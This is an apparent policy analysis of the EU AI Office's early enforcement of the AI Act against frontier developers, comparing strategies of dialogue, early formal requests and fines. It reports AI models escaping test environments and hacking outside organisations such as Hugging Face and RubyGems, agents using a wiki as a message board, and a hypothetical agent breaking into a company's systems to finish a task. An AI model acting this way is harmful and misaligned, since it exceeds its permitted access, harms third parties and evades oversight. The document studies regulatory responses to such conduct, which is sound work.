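Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's X, whose AI arm makes the Grok models, signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

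X accepted the chapter that applies only to frontier developers but rejected the chapters on transparency and copyright, which apply to every developer. It apparently found it easier to promise a risk framework it would write itself than to make commitments about documentation and copyright.

The Commission promised to treat companies that signed as acting in good faith until August 2026, even if they had not yet carried out all their commitments. This was deliberate leniency, like that of France's data protection authority in 2018. The Commission gave up little by promising this, since it had no power to fine that year. Signatories probably benefited mainly from the reassurance that the Commission wouldn't hold first-year gaps against them later.

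The Commission had also hoped to get independent information during the grace year. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the scientific panel to monitor models until its own powers began. But when the Commission announced the start of enforcement in August 2026, it said the panel had "recently held its first meeting". The panel can't have contributed much by then, so the AI Office must have depended mostly on what developers chose to tell it.

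### What a year of dialogue achieved

The AI Office's main tool in the grace year was the technical compliance dialogue. On its help page, the European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and says it used them to improve how developers assess and reduce systemic risks. It also says the dialogues would continue after August and probably intensify. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, saw the approach before August first-hand and describes it as very cooperative in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

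The dialogues are private, so outsiders can't tell which practices they changed. The AI Office also has to trust much of what developers write in their risk frameworks and model reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaign groups including The Future Society complained in a November 2026 open letter that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations.

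Outsiders can check the published summaries of training content. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published in August 2026, says that many developers had provided only sketchy information or none. As early as September 2025, Uuk noted concerns in *The EU AI Act Newsletter* about whether OpenAI had complied with the Act for GPT-5, which it had released five days after the duties began.

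A missing summary isn't always a breach, because the deadline for older models is August 2027. But the Commission sent formal questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv that it had contacted developers that had not published the summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright.

This is the closest thing to a public measure of compliance at the end of the grace year. We can't turn it into a rate without knowing how many developers the Act covers, but it does show that some companies ignored the regulator's requests when it had no power to enforce them. A missing summary is easy to spot, so these companies can't have expected the omission to go unnoticed. They may have judged that a detailed summary would help copyright holders sue them, and that waiting would bring no penalty before August 2026.

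### The July 2026 incidents

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broken into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 31 July, Anthropic said that its models had hacked into three outside organisations during testing (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*). The Commission's enforcement powers took effect two days later.

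Accounts differ on how the EU found out about the incidents. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from "a company blog post", according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. He also urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. But *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before they went public.

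Both could be right if Benifei meant that Parliament and the public learned about the incident from the blog post. Other reporting confirms that OpenAI notified the AI Office, but the official gave no dates. A developer could inform the Commission first but only an hour before publishing, so without dates outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the incident "without undue delay", as the Act requires.

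The Commission's first public response was mild. Senior officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The official who described the private notifications did not rule out more formal steps. The Digital SME Alliance, a trade association for small technology companies, had already complained to Soares that Europe's response to the OpenAI incident "has been silence".

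The Commission had few formal options that week. The detailed rules for evaluations and fining proceedings did not take effect until 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The AI Office sent its first requests two weeks later.

### The first formal requests

Some of the August requests covered safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI could steal a model. It also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators, how they act on outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor people's use of a model after its release. The other requests, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and transparency.

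*AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts* (Borak, 2026) reported on 31 July that the AI Office would probably begin with problems common to all developers, such as safety and security. The Office's copyright work instead followed up on specific gaps from the grace year, namely missing summaries and unanswered questions. This work is the part of the Office's record that most resembles an enforcement pyramid, because the Office asked informally first and then used a formal power on companies that did not reply.

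Mätzler describes the letters slightly differently. In his account, the AI Office sent questions to developers of general-purpose models and added questions about Article 55 for frontier developers. He infers from the letters that the AI Office expected developers to have used the grace year to check whether the rules applied to them, draft their documentation, appoint a representative, and either sign the Code or find another way to comply.

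The letters were titled "Simple request for information". The Act's newer rules on AI products use that term for a request that a company is free to ignore. Euractiv likewise says a fine is possible only after a second request, although Article 91 has no such step for model developers.

The AI Office may have chosen to give developers a second chance that the law doesn't require, or it may just have reused a familiar template. Either way, a developer that didn't answer because the letter was labelled "simple" would be taking a risk, and the AI Office would have an awkward first case if it tried to fine that developer.

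### Who received them?

The Commission did not name the recipients, and the published descriptions of them don't quite match. In August, Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers of "the most advanced" models had received requests, and that others had not because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with them for months. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the requests went mainly to companies outside the informal dialogue. In October, Virkkunen said that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026).

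These statements are compatible if some developers of advanced models had stayed out of the dialogue. The phrase "around the world" may refer to Chinese developers, but that is a guess.

The number of recipients is also uncertain. Euractiv gives "more than 30" for the copyright strand alone, while Cornelißen applies that figure to all the first requests. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) says only "dozens". The difference between these counts is probably small, since few companies make frontier models and some were exempted.

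Sparing the companies that were already talking to the AI Office follows the logic of responsive regulation. Developers that cooperate avoid formal demands, and those that stay away can see how to get the same treatment. This also saves the office effort. It had 145 staff in July, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. The Commission had proposed 38 more, but they depended on the 2027 budget. McNeil describes the additional 38 as a team the EU was already adding, but Soares's account is more specific about the funding, so the AI Office probably handled the first replies without them.

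But a company can talk to the regulator without complying. Scholz warned that agencies which can't observe a firm's conduct tend to judge it by its attitude, and the AI Office took a similar risk with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had signed the Code and were in regular contact with the Commission, but they had also just reported the two best-known safety failures in the industry. As late as mid-September, the Commission would not say whether either had received a formal request.

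### Incidents that went unreported

On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German-language wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On 11 September independent researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, in May. OpenAI had not disclosed either incident at the time. It said the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

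A Commission spokesman then confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with the company. In a further case, Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

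| Developer | Affected party | How it became public | Did the developer report it to the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | OpenAI disclosed it in July | Yes |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it on 31 July | Yes, at least privately, according to a Commission official |
| OpenAI | Wiki in Graz | OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | Accounts conflict |
| OpenAI | RubyGems | Researchers disclosed it on 11 September | Not formally, as of 18 September |
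| Google | Three companies | Google disclosed it on 18 September | Unknown |

On the wiki, Cornelißen says the Commission confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Perhaps OpenAI filed something that the Commission did not count as a proper report, or filed its report only after the story broke. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that incident reports "are not just a tick-box" but declined to say when OpenAI's had arrived.

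OpenAI may not have broken the law by not reporting the RubyGems incident. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents", but it isn't clear how serious an incident must be to qualify. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the term narrowly, since the only incident it clearly reported was also the worst. In mid-September, the company announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster.

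A narrow reading matters because the AI Office relies on developers to report failures in their own systems. Outsiders found the RubyGems incident, and about four months passed between the incident and its disclosure. Every unreported incident lowers the chance of discovery and therefore the expected fine, which weakens deterrence.

The AI Office has opened other routes for people to send it information. According to the European Commission, the general complaint tool is for infringements by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises. People who work with model developers can use a whistleblower tool, and companies that build on a model have their own channel. None of these is clearly meant for independent researchers, like those in the RubyGems case, who have a complaint about a model.

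### Talk of a recall

On 11 September, the day the RubyGems findings appeared, a journalist asked Regnier about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. He said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that the Commission could evaluate models, demand that developers reduce risks, and in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen points out that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly over specific incidents.

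This was only loosely a warning by the definition used here. Regnier neither accused a particular company of breaking a particular rule nor set a deadline for correcting anything. The cookie campaigns suggest that warnings work best when they do both. He also threatened the most severe measure, a recall, when the AI Office had publicly used only the lowest of its formal powers. Recalling a widely used model would disrupt thousands of European businesses, so developers may doubt that the Commission would do it over incidents like these. Regnier also mentioned an evaluation and a specific order, which were more credible threats.

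### Formal questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel. The agenda covered incidents in which developers had lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI systems that improve themselves, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Virkkunen opened the meeting. Five days later, in a speech in Dublin, she said that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and had sent requests for information.

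The same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of that report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. If this is accurate, the AI Office treated these two companies as it had treated the firms that ignored its copyright questions: it asked informally first, then used its powers when it did not get what it needed.

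Virkkunen's speeches don't confirm this. She did not name either company in Dublin, and the subjects she listed (security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use models) were the same ones she had described to Euractiv in August, so she may have been talking only about the earlier requests. A Commission spokesperson gave clearer confirmation in December, saying that the Commission had sent requests to both companies and received their replies.

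In November, the news site Rapporteur reported that the Commission had asked both companies for more information. As Uuk summarises the report, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

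It is unclear whether these were new letters. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's sources, who date the requests to October and say they were for more detail on the breaches and on whether any EU organisation was affected. Those requests overlap heavily with the November questions. Rapporteur's word "additional" suggests a second round, but it could also mean additional to what the companies had volunteered. Either way, the question about changed practices lets the two companies show that they have corrected their faults before the Commission decides whether to open a case.

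None of these reports mention a request to Google about the incident it disclosed in September. The Commission may have sent one without journalists hearing of it, or it may regard that incident as less serious. If neither is true, OpenAI and Anthropic could fairly complain of unequal treatment.

### Does the Act cover models still in testing?

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during the companies' own tests, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such tests. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a developer puts a model on the market, and the definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. On one reading of these exclusions, a frontier developer's duties under the Act begin when it releases the model, and other laws, such as those against hacking, govern what happens in its laboratory before then.

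Article 2 makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", which the Act does cover. The Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, to gather data. An escape from a closed test fits this definition badly, even if the model reaches the real world by breaking into a company's systems, because the definition describes something a developer plans.

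Supporters of a wider reading of the Act can rely on Article 55, which requires frontier developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that "may stem from the development" of a model as well as from its release or use. Developers must also notify the Commission once they know that a model will reach the compute threshold, which can be well before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. These provisions would make little sense if nothing in the Act applied before release.

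One way to reconcile the two sets of provisions could be to read the Act as covering how a developer built and tested a model, but only once the developer has released it. The Commission could then examine the testing of any model on the EU market, but not of a model that a company keeps for internal use, however capable. This would be a serious gap, because such a model could still escape the company's control.

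One of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face incident was unreleased and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, the exclusion for pre-release work would not cover OpenAI's handling of it, even in an internal test.

According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument concerns the company's general system for managing risk more than the test itself. If the same weak system also governs released models, the Commission can argue that the incidents are evidence of a breach that the Act clearly covers, rather than the breach itself.

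That approach would also help with a timing problem. The July incidents happened before the Commission could fine anyone, so a company could argue that it shouldn't be penalised for them retrospectively. But a risk assessment that was still inadequate after 2 August would be a continuing breach.

The dispute affects reporting as well as fines. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident but might not require developers to report future ones. Herbosch sits on the scientific panel, though its experts serve in a personal capacity. If he and Bastians are right, the AI Office can't count on the developer to report the next escape.

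The Court of Justice would have to settle whether the Act covers companies' tests, and no case has reached it. A company could have forced a dispute by refusing to answer on the ground that the Act does not cover its tests. OpenAI and Anthropic both replied, which avoids the dispute for now without conceding that the Act covers their tests.

### Where things stood in early December

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to formally investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc.

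No public report describes an evaluation of a model under Article 92, an order to reduce a risk, or binding commitments. The Commission does not have to announce every step, so some could have happened in private. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 10 September and was testing both, as Cornelißen notes. This testing was not an AI Office evaluation. Anthropic had offered ENISA access to an earlier Mythos model before the Commission could demand it, according to Agence Europe.

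So far the Commission has moved at least as fast under the AI Act as it did under the Digital Services Act. It sent its first request three weeks after its AI Act powers began, compared with about seven weeks after the largest platforms' duties began under the Digital Services Act, although it had already had a year of informal contact with AI developers. It opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against X, just under four months after those duties began. Proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic in December or January would come four to six months after its AI Act powers began.

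## In what order should the AI Office use guidance, warnings and fines?

The Commission must now decide whether to open its first case against a frontier developer, and officials, companies and campaigners disagree about what it should do. Older studies of enforcement only partly settle the question, because frontier developers differ from the firms studied.

### How frontier developers differ from mines and paper mills

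Only a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk, and each deals with the AI Office again whenever it releases one. Tit-for-tat suits these repeated dealings. With so few firms, though, the regulator needs every one of them to comply. Britain's cookie campaign worked well even though 21 of 1,000 websites were still failing at the end, but if one frontier developer in ten ignores the rules, it may account for most of the danger.

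Developers also know far more about their models than the regulator does. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge of risk gets stuck in separate companies. The developer knows its model's limitations and failure modes but not how customers will use it. Customers know how they use the model but may never hear about the failure modes, probably because the developer keeps them confidential. Some risks appear only when several companies' technologies interact, so nobody knows about them in advance. Microsoft, which has signed the Code of Practice, funded this research, and the paper's argument for sharing out responsibility suits large developers in some respects. The description still seems right, so the AI Office depends heavily on what developers choose to tell it.

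Some harms would be permanent, such as the theft of a model's weights, which no recall can get back once they are copied. Responsive regulation normally escalates after a firm has misbehaved, which is too late for this kind of breach. Reed and colleagues conclude that retrospective supervision stops working for managing the risks of autonomous AI. They focus mainly on businesses that use AI, such as banks, but the problem is worse for developers, whose mistakes can reach every customer at once.

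Finally, a developer can avoid the AI Office by launching a model everywhere except Europe, whereas a coal mine can't move to avoid an inspector. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new model from the EU because it found the regulatory environment unpredictable. Europeans briefly lost access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026, when the US administration restricted them for users outside the United States. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called this a further step towards making such cut-offs normal. However, the US government made that decision, not the developer, and access returned within three weeks. A developer that chose to stay away would give up a very large market, so a threat to delay a release is more believable than a threat to leave. Europeans would also still face some risks if a developer left, because a model released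 only in America can still attack computers in Europe.

### How many people the AI Office has

The AI Office has grown quickly from a small base. In December 2024, Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament, wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* that the office had around 85 staff, only about 30 of whom worked on implementing the AI Act. He wanted more than 200 people implementing it within a year. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* put the office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half the initial budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, and reported that at least two staff had left for the institute.

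Agence Europe reported that the office had grown to over 140 staff by mid-2026 and that most of its AI safety unit had a technical background, particularly in cybersecurity. The trade site Forkast puts the total at about 165 after a further round of hiring.

According to Christoph, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. That figure covers only part of the office's work, while Forkast's covers all of it. In July 2026 the office had 72 people working on regulation, compliance and AI safety, less than half of what Pour Demain recommends, and some of them work on AI products. Pour Demain also campaigns for stricter enforcement, so its estimate isn't neutral. Nobody has published how many staff a contested case against a frontier developer would need.

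The AI Office can draw on outside expertise. The European Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to support its work on testing models. The Commission can also hire members of its scientific panel to carry out evaluations without an open call for applicants. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface suggests the AI Office and the Commission's Digital Services Act team share their risk assessments. That would help most with companies that both teams supervise, such as OpenAI.

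### Dialogue first

The European Commission's declared position is to talk first and to use its formal powers when talking isn't enough.

Industry wants something similar but goes further. CCIA Europe (2026), the Brussels arm of the trade association for large technology companies, said in its comments on the draft procedural rules that it was ready to support "proportionate and innovation-friendly" enforcement. It asked the Commission to demand access to a model only as a last resort, and preferably through the interface that ordinary customers use. It also wanted companies to have at least four weeks to answer preliminary findings, and up to two months in complex cases. The deadline was 14 days in the draft, and the Commission settled on 21.

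Both the Commission and CCIA Europe favour dialogue, but the Commission wants to keep strong powers in reserve, as Ayres and Braithwaite advised, whereas CCIA Europe wants those powers to be narrower. Other companies wanted more time rather than more talks. In July 2025 nearly 50 chief executives of European companies asked for a two-year pause in some of the Act's duties because they found the rules unclear, according to Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door*.

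The AI Office has good reason to start with dialogue. A formal request has to specify the information the Commission wants, and officials can't ask about a danger that hasn't occurred to them. A developer's engineers may mention it if they trust the officials. Dialogue can also take place before a release, when the developer can still make changes easily and nobody has been hurt. Nobody yet knows how thorough a risk assessment must be, so officials who fined a developer today for an inadequate one would be punishing it for failing to guess the standard.

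However, the Commission doesn't say how it decides that a dialogue is insufficient, or how long it waits before deciding. A developer that wants to delay can keep sending thoughtful replies. Its competitors can't see the conversation, so they learn nothing from it about what the office expects.

### Early and visible use of powers

Christoph argued in May 2026 that the AI Office's first months would shape how developers behave for years. He suggested asking every company that had signed the Code for information on how it was meeting its commitments. This would make such requests routine and expose gaps before they became accepted practice. He thought that if the office waited for a failure, developers would conclude that it only reacts. He also wanted it to hold structured dialogues early and turn the results into binding commitments, because accepting vague assurances would lead developers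 to think it was unwilling to confront them.

In their open letter to EU leaders of November 2026, The Future Society, Pour Demain and the French AI safety centre CeSIA asked for more, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. As Uuk summarises it, they want the Commission to follow its information requests with the "full escalation ladder", from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what developers declare, such as the computing power they used and their test results. Voss also complained in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, but Uuk doesn't report him proposing an order of steps.

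The AI Office can use its powers early without fining anyone. It can request information without accusing a developer of wrongdoing, and if every frontier developer receives a request, none has reason to feel singled out. The same is true of evaluations, which can find a dangerous flaw before anyone exploits it. A visible first step also shows other developers that the Office is active, which matters because they expect it to be less tough with each month that passes without visible action.

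The August requests were only half of what Christoph had proposed, because the AI Office sent none to developers that were already in close dialogue with it. As a result, receiving a formal letter became a sign of disfavour.

The law makes routine evaluations difficult, because the AI Office may evaluate a model for compliance only when it lacks information. The office could instead use its separate power to investigate systemic risks, but CCIA Europe would probably object if it did so routinely. Routine evaluations would also occupy the office's scarcest staff.

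### Sorting breaches by kind

A third strategy would vary the order by type of breach. The Commission would move quickly to a fine when a developer ignores a request for information, gives a false answer or hides a serious incident. It would start with dialogue when a developer has acted but it is unsettled whether it did enough, as with most risk assessments.

Neither the Commission, CCIA Europe, Christoph nor the open letter proposes this division. France's data protection authority set a precedent for it in 2018, when it strictly enforced long-established principles but was lenient about new duties. The AI Office's copyright requests to unresponsive companies followed a similar logic.

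Sorting breaches this way is fair, because every company understands that it must answer a letter from its regulator truthfully. The better reason is that all the other tools depend on honest information. Officials who hold a dialogue with a developer that lies are worse off than if they had held none, because they come away wrongly reassured.

Sorting works only as a rule about when to punish, and the AI Office should decide how soon to examine a model based on how serious the possible harm is. Under sorting, a developer that forgets to answer a letter is fined, while one that barely tests whether its model can help build a biological weapon is called to a meeting. This would be a serious flaw if the Commission could only issue fines, but a fine is a poor way to stop an urgent danger. Before it has decided whether anyone deserves a penalty, the Commission can demand access to the model,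 require safeguards or, in an emergency, keep the model off the market.

It can also be hard to tell whether a breach is clear. A developer accused of hiding a serious incident may argue that the incident wasn't serious, so the quick route suits only cases where any reasonable company would have reported the incident.

### What if the first case fails in court?

Opponents of early penalties worry that the Commission will bring a case it can't win. A defeat would lose the Commission that fine and also weaken the threat of later ones. The developer in the earlier example can save €50 million by skipping a safety evaluation and sees a 20% chance of a €300 million fine. The expected fine is €60 million, ignoring delay, so the developer does the evaluation. If an early defeat lowers its estimate of the Commission's chances in court from 80% to 50%, the overall chance of a fine falls to 12.5%.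 The expected fine is then €37.5 million, less than the €50 million saved, so the developer skips the evaluation.

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic could lead to such a defeat. Constantin reports that lawyers doubt the Act covers tests. If the Commission based its first fine on the escapes themselves, it would have to argue that the Act does cover tests, against two of the best-funded opponents it could face.

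Waiting doesn't remove this risk, because the law stays unclear until a court rules on it. But the Commission can choose which point to test first. A case about an unanswered request would involve simple facts and a clear duty, so the Commission would probably win it. Developers would learn little from that win about how to assess risk, but it would show that the Commission can carry a case through.

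### Would fines make developers hide incidents?

The AI Office relies on developers to report their own failures, and a developer may keep quiet if every report leads to a fine. No one has been fined under the AI Act yet, so the size of this effect can't be measured, but simple arithmetic can show what it depends on.

Let *B* be the fine for the failure behind an incident, *s* the share of it that a developer still pays if it reports promptly, *H* the extra fine for hiding the incident, and *d* the chance that the AI Office finds out anyway. Assume that the Commission fines every failure it learns about. A developer that cares only about fines will report if

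*sB* < *d*(*B* + *H*).

Suppose *B* is €100 million. The table shows how large the extra fine for hiding must be before reporting becomes the cheaper choice.

| Reduction for a prompt report | 30% chance of discovery | 60% chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| None | €233 million | €67 million |
| Half | €67 million | No extra fine needed |
| 80% | No extra fine needed | No extra fine needed |

If the Commission gave no reduction for self-reporting and was unlikely to discover failures, it would have to fine developers more than twice as much for hiding a failure as for the failure itself. A generous reduction makes this unnecessary. So fines don't have to discourage reporting, but they do when a developer that confesses pays about as much as one that gets caught. A German regulator applied this logic when it gave the chat site Knuddels a small fine.

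Raising the chance of discovery helps too. Besides whistleblowers, companies that build on a model can complain if its developer fails to report incidents, as CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* notes. An attack on another company also leaves traces that outsiders may find, as they did in the RubyGems case.

It is harder to get companies to report near misses. If a model tries to escape a test and fails, nobody outside the company will know unless an employee talks, so *d* is close to zero and even the threat of a large fine does little. The regulator could learn a great deal from these events, so it may do better to promise that a prompt and complete report of a near miss won't lead to a fine.

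The formula leaves out bad publicity and lawsuits from victims, both of which give companies more reason not to report. The Commission can't waive a victim's right to sue. It can keep a first report confidential for a while, but at some point confidentiality conflicts with warning others.

### Good documents and weak tests

Any of these strategies could lead companies to produce good paperwork without changing their models. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. It finds that awareness of responsible AI has grown and that guidelines, toolkits and documentation have spread, but that the staff responsible for this work often lack the training and support to do it properly. It recommends that regulation put "substantive accountability over procedural compliance".

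Their evidence is mostly interviews, and only two of the 161 studies were controlled experiments. Five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft, and most of the studies concern topics such as fairness and transparency, not frontier risks. Still, the problem turns up in so many other kinds of AI work that dangerous-capability testing probably has it too. Deng and colleagues also suggest that companies build up their capacity when they expect regulation, so the prospect of a check may help before the check happens.

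This objection applies most strongly to sorting breaches by kind. If the Commission fines companies only for late or missing answers, they will hire people to answer on time. The objection also applies to dialogue, since officials who discuss a document tend to get a better document. The best reply is the open letter's, which is to verify what developers report. The AI Office could pick one result from each developer's report without notice and try to reproduce it, rather than repeat every test. Developers would have to take care over every result because they wouldn't know which one the office would check.

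### Should signing the Code bring lenience?

Christoph wants the Commission to make its lighter treatment of signatories visible, so that Meta faces a clear choice between accepting the Code and accepting heavier scrutiny.

The AI Office can reasonably ask signatories fewer questions, because the Code already requires them to send it much of the information it would otherwise have to request. But signing is only a promise to follow the Code, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had signed before their incidents. If signing also protected a company from penalties, the regulator would be rewarding the easiest form of cooperation and punishing other companies for refusing to sign a code that is voluntary under the law.

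When the Commission considers commitments under the Code in setting a fine, it could reasonably reduce the fine for a signatory that carried them out. A signatory that misled the AI Office has broken the law and its own promise, and deserves no reduction for having made it.

### A cooperative signatory with a weak risk assessment

How far the strategies differ in practice is easier to see with dates. The three companies that follow are invented.

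Alder has signed the Code. It releases a model on 1 March 2027 and sends the AI Office a report that bases its estimate of the risk of cyberattacks on tests of Alder's previous model. Alder has not tested the new model with the hacking tools that customers can attach to it. It answers every question politely and quickly.

If the office starts with dialogue, officials raise the gap with Alder on 15 March, and Alder delivers new tests on 30 June. This takes few resources, and nobody outside the office and Alder hears about it. If the tests show that the model is dangerous, it will already have been on sale for four months.

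An office that prefers visible action sends Alder a formal request on 15 March, with answers due by 12 April. The answers leave gaps, so the office consults the AI Board and demands access to the model on 10 May. If the evaluation ends in July and raises the "serious and substantiated concern" that the Act requires, the Commission can order safeguards, or invite Alder to a structured dialogue and make its promises binding in September.

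A fine would take much longer. If the Commission opened proceedings on 1 September 2027 and sent preliminary findings on 1 March 2028, Alder would have until at least 22 March to reply. Under the EU's other digital laws, the Commission has taken nine to 16 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine. At that pace, Alder would be fined between December 2028 and July 2029. By then it would probably have replaced the model.

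Under the sorting strategy, the AI Office would also begin by talking, because nobody has defined an adequate test. But it would give Alder a written deadline of 30 April and demand access to the model if Alder missed it, or sooner if early results looked alarming. It would then publish what it expects of such tests, without naming Alder, so that the next developer to make the same mistake couldn't say it hadn't known.

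### A non-signatory that ignores a request

Birch has a yearly turnover of €2 billion and has not signed the Code. On 1 February 2027 the Commission sends it a request for information with a deadline of 1 March, and the letter mentions the fine for not answering. Birch could ask for an extension before the deadline if it gave good reasons, but it does not reply.

The Commission now has everything it needs to start a fining case. Under its procedural rules, it could open proceedings on 8 March, send preliminary findings on 12 April and receive any reply by 3 May. A fine of up to €60 million could follow in June. No case under the Digital Services Act or the Digital Markets Act has moved that fast, but those cases involved complicated facts, while this one is about a letter that got no reply. Even at the nine-month pace of the quickest of those cases, the fine would come in January 2028.

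Christoph's approach and the sorting strategy lead to much the same result here. An office committed to dialogue might send a reminder in March, arrange a call in April and set a new deadline of 1 June. Birch would gain three months by staying silent, and other companies that heard about it would know that the first deadline wasn't firm.

The fine wouldn't produce the documents, and the Commission can't add a daily penalty, but it has other ways to press Birch. The AI Office can evaluate a model when it has insufficient information, so by not replying, Birch has made it easier for the office to demand access to its model. The Commission can also send a second request, and ignoring that would presumably be a new breach with its own fine. Withdrawing the model from the EU wouldn't erase the first breach, since the Commission has at least five years to punish it.

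### A developer that reports a serious incident late

Cedar has signed the Code. On 10 May 2027 a customer in Rotterdam gives Cedar's agents a routine task, and the agents break into another company's systems to complete it. Cedar learns of this on 12 May and fixes the fault within days. It reports the incident fully and accurately on 30 June, seven weeks after finding out.

Because the model was on the market and in ordinary use, Cedar can't rely on the research exemption. The Act requires a report "without undue delay" and doesn't specify a number of days, but seven weeks would be hard to defend for a break-in that Cedar had already understood and repaired. The Commission could go straight to proceedings, because no earlier step is compulsory. If the breach of the Act ended with the report, the Commission would have until the end of June 2032 to impose a fine, or longer if it took investigative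 steps in the meantime.

An office that puts dialogue first would accept the report, discuss the repair and take no further action. Cedar would feel that it had eventually done the right thing. Other developers, if they heard, would learn that reporting after seven weeks is acceptable. The open letter's supporters would probably want the office to open a case over both the late report and the weakness that let the agents break in.

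The sorting strategy calls for a quick fine for the delay alone, but that fine could discourage a company that is already late from reporting at all. Suppose that in late June, with Cedar's report already overdue, its lawyers see a 30% chance that the AI Office will hear about the incident from someone else, and expect a fine of €200 million if it does. Staying silent then costs €60 million on average, so Cedar will report if the usual fine for a late report is €20 million, but not if it is €80 million. A fine for lateness has to stay well below the expected cost of hiding the incident, and it should grow with each week of delay so that a company gains nothing by waiting.

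Cedar's report would deserve much less credit if a company that builds on its model had complained to the AI Office nine days earlier, on 21 June, because Cedar might have known that the facts were about to come out. The complaint would also restrain the Commission a little, because the Commission would have to hear the complainant before dropping any proceedings it had opened in response.

### Where the strategies diverge

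| | Dialogue first | Early use of powers | Sorting by kind of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: weak risk assessment | New tests by 30 June 2027, nothing public | Evaluation from May, binding commitments in September | Deadline of 30 April, evaluation if Alder misses it |
| Birch: ignored request | New deadline of 1 June 2027 | Fine possible in June, and an evaluation | Fine possible in June |
| Cedar: late incident report | Repairs and no fine | Case about the delay and the underlying weakness | Small fine for the delay, dialogue about the weakness |

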